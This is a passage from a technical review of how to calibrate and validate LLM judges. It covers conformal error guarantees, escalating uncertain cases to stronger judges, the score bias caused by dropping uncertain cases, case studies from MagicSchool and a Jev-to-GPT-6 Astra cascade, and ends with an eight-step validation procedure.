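The procedure guarantees that, for at least 90% of the labelled samples that could be drawn, the chosen threshold will keep the true error rate within the target. This holds only if the labelled responses come from the same population as the new ones, so the guarantee doesn't apply when a user labels one model's responses and then grades another's. The error rate may still stay within the target in that case. When Jung and colleagues set thresholds on some chat models and tested them on others, the judges met the target more than 90% of the time.

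The guarantee also covers only the average error rate over all the verdicts kept. An average of 5% could combine 2% among rejections with 8% among acceptances, or many errors in one subject with almost none in the others. A user who mainly wants to avoid false positives should run the procedure on accepted responses alone.

Several later methods use *conformal risk control*, which also sets a threshold on labelled data and makes no assumption about how the scores are distributed. *SCOPE* (2026) uses it to limit the error rate among a judge's accepted choices between two responses. In *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026), the judge leaves uncertain pairs undecided, and a person can then review them. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) extends such guarantees to more than two candidates. Conformal guarantees are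 often weaker than the one in *Trust or Escalate* because they hold on average over possible labelled samples, so a particular sample can still produce a threshold that misses the target.

Badshah and colleagues set two thresholds jointly. When the judge is uncertain about a case, the case goes to a second mode of evaluation, and the judge abstains only if it is still uncertain. This kept more verdicts than abstaining immediately, and the observed error rate never exceeded the target in their tests.

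### Passing uncertain cases to another judge

The stronger judge can see the first judge's verdict or decide independently. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) has it decide independently, because seeing the verdict would give it more information but make its errors depend on the first judge's. This design also costs less than having every judge grade every response.

The savings from escalating only uncertain cases to a stronger judge depend on the first judge and the dataset. In *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), the first judge was so rarely confident that 92% to 100% of cases went to the stronger one, and the only usable threshold accepted almost nothing on other benchmarks. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), with thresholds chosen in hindsight, a decision model matched the best LLM judge on three datasets without escalating any cases, but it had to escalate every case in a set of health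 questions.

### Why dropping uncertain cases biases a score

Leaving unreviewed uncertain cases out of a benchmark score can bias it, because those cases usually differ from the rest. For example, if a model gives 1,000 responses and the verifier is confident about 800 of them, the accuracy on those 800 may not match the accuracy on all 1,000.

| Responses | Total | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
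| Confident verdict | 800 | 540 | 67.5% |
| Uncertain verdict | 200 | 60 | 30.0% |
| All | 1,000 | 600 | 60.0% |

Even if every confident verdict is right, dropping the less confident ones raises the score from 60.0% to 67.5%. The effect differs between models, because those that hedge or write long answers will have more of their responses dropped.

The cases that Jung's judges left undecided were also harder for human annotators, who agreed with each other 81.5% of the time on those cases and 90.2% on the rest. With A-VERT, the gaps were narrower on multiple-choice questions than on bAbI, so dropping answers with narrow gaps would also shift the mix of questions toward bAbI.

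The unbiased score is a weighted average, where c is the share of responses with confident verdicts:

accuracy = c × accuracy of confident cases + (1 − c) × accuracy of uncertain cases

People can estimate the last term by labeling a random sample of the 200 uncertain cases instead of all of them, although sampling adds some uncertainty to the score.

### MagicSchool's evaluators

MagicSchool makes AI tools for schools and checks their output with 21 LLM judges. Each judge looks for one kind of fault, such as unsafe advice or excessive praise, and analysts review the flagged responses. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes how false alarms came to dominate the flags and how the company responded.

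The team now flags a response only if the judge fails it in all of up to five runs. It uses the judge model that best suits each evaluator. It also changed the instructions so that the judge fails a response only for clear faults, for example by requiring the fault to dominate the response or by replacing long checklists with one overall judgment.

| On 2,482 invented test cases | Before | After |
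|---|---|---|
| Flags | 4,002 | 88 |
| Confirmed faults | 24 | 43 |
| Precision per flag | 0.6% | 48.9% |

MagicSchool's evaluators had low precision at the start mostly because the faults they were looking for hardly ever occurred. The 21 evaluators made about 52,000 judgments, so 3,978 false flags amount to a false positive rate of 7.6%. A-VERT's rate was almost the same, at 7.5%, but its precision was 98% because most of the responses it graded were correct. MagicSchool's false positive rate later fell to about 0.09%.

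To check that the evaluators still caught serious faults, the team tested them on 570 invented cases with obvious violations. Every evaluator caught all of its cases. The smallest set had 12 cases, so that evaluator's true detection rate could be as low as 73.5%. The test also doesn't measure how many moderate faults the evaluators now miss.

The improvement in precision is also less certain than it appears. The team used the same 2,482 cases to choose the settings and to measure the result. It checked the early flags partly with fixed rules but the later ones entirely by hand. Of the 43 confirmed faults, 30 were malformed or cut-off responses, so the results are weak evidence of precision on safety or teaching quality. Still, Rohlfs and colleagues give a good reason to keep checking a judge after deployment. When a vendor upgraded one judge model, the pass rate for factual accuracy fell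 from 97% to 11% in a day, although the products had not become less accurate.

### A cascade from Jev to GPT-6 Astra

*Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) tested whether a cheap decision model can handle the easy cases and leave the rest to a large language model. The decision model, Jev, first judged whether a document supported each claim, and GPT-6 Astra decided the claims on which Jev's confidence was low. The researchers simulated this with stored answers to 495 human-labelled claims. Both researchers work for a company that sells claim verification, and they released their predictions and code.

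In the table, balanced accuracy is the average over 11 datasets, and the false positive rate is the share of unsupported claims that the system accepted.

| System | Balanced accuracy | False positive rate | Cost per 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev alone | 73.3% | 23.2% | $0.05 |
| Jev, then GPT-6 Astra for 29.9% of claims | 74.1% | 19.2% | $2.92 |
| GPT-6 Astra alone | 73.8% | 14.1% | $8.93 |
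| Perfect choice of claims to pass on | 82.9% | 12.1% | $1.60 |

The combination cost a third as much as GPT-6 Astra alone, with no detectable difference in balanced accuracy. But its rate of accepting unsupported claims was 5.1 points higher (95% interval: 1.5 to 9.1), and this is the more serious error for a system meant to catch them. The combination cost 61 times as much as Jev alone, and its gain in balanced accuracy over Jev could be due to chance.

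Jev's confidence contributed little to the saving. Passing a random 30.9% of claims to the stronger model gave 73.4% balanced accuracy for $2.81, while choosing the same share by confidence gave 74.0% for $2.94. Choosing by confidence did better than choosing at random at all six shares tested, but the sample was too small to confirm the advantage. Jev's confidence separated its right verdicts from its wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.72. Jev also gave full confidence to 10 verdicts that were wrong, so no threshold could have sent those claims to the stronger model.

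The results also show why the threshold needs to be chosen on separate data from the claims used for scoring. When Do Rosario and Atef used the same claims for both, balanced accuracy appeared to be 75.8%, 1.7 points too high. Even with separate data, the choice was unstable. Across 1,000 repetitions, the procedure usually chose one of two thresholds, one that passed 17% of claims on and another that passed 65% on.

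### A validation procedure

The following steps apply to rerankers, trained verifiers and LLM judges.

1. Write down what counts as a match, including rules for hedges, missing units and extra detail, and decide how to count refusals.
2. Draw a random sample of responses from every model in the comparison. Have two people label them without seeing the verifier's verdicts, and settle their disagreements.
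3. Use part of the sample to choose the threshold and fit any calibration map. Keep the rest for measurement.
4. On the second part, measure recall and specificity separately for each model, with intervals. If they differ clearly between models, don't share one correction.
5. Send uncertain verdicts to a stronger judge or a person, and include the results in the score. If there are too many to review, label a random sample of them.
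6. Report the raw score and the corrected score. State which correction was used, how many labels it relied on and which sources of uncertainty the interval covers.
7. Audit the verdicts with the highest confidence, since these would otherwise escape review. Check random samples of acceptances and rejections separately. About 300 verdicts without an error are enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the error rate in a group is below 1%. If there are errors, sort them by type and look for more of the same kind.
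8. Repeat the checks on a fresh sample after any change to the verifier, its prompt, the benchmark or the models under test.
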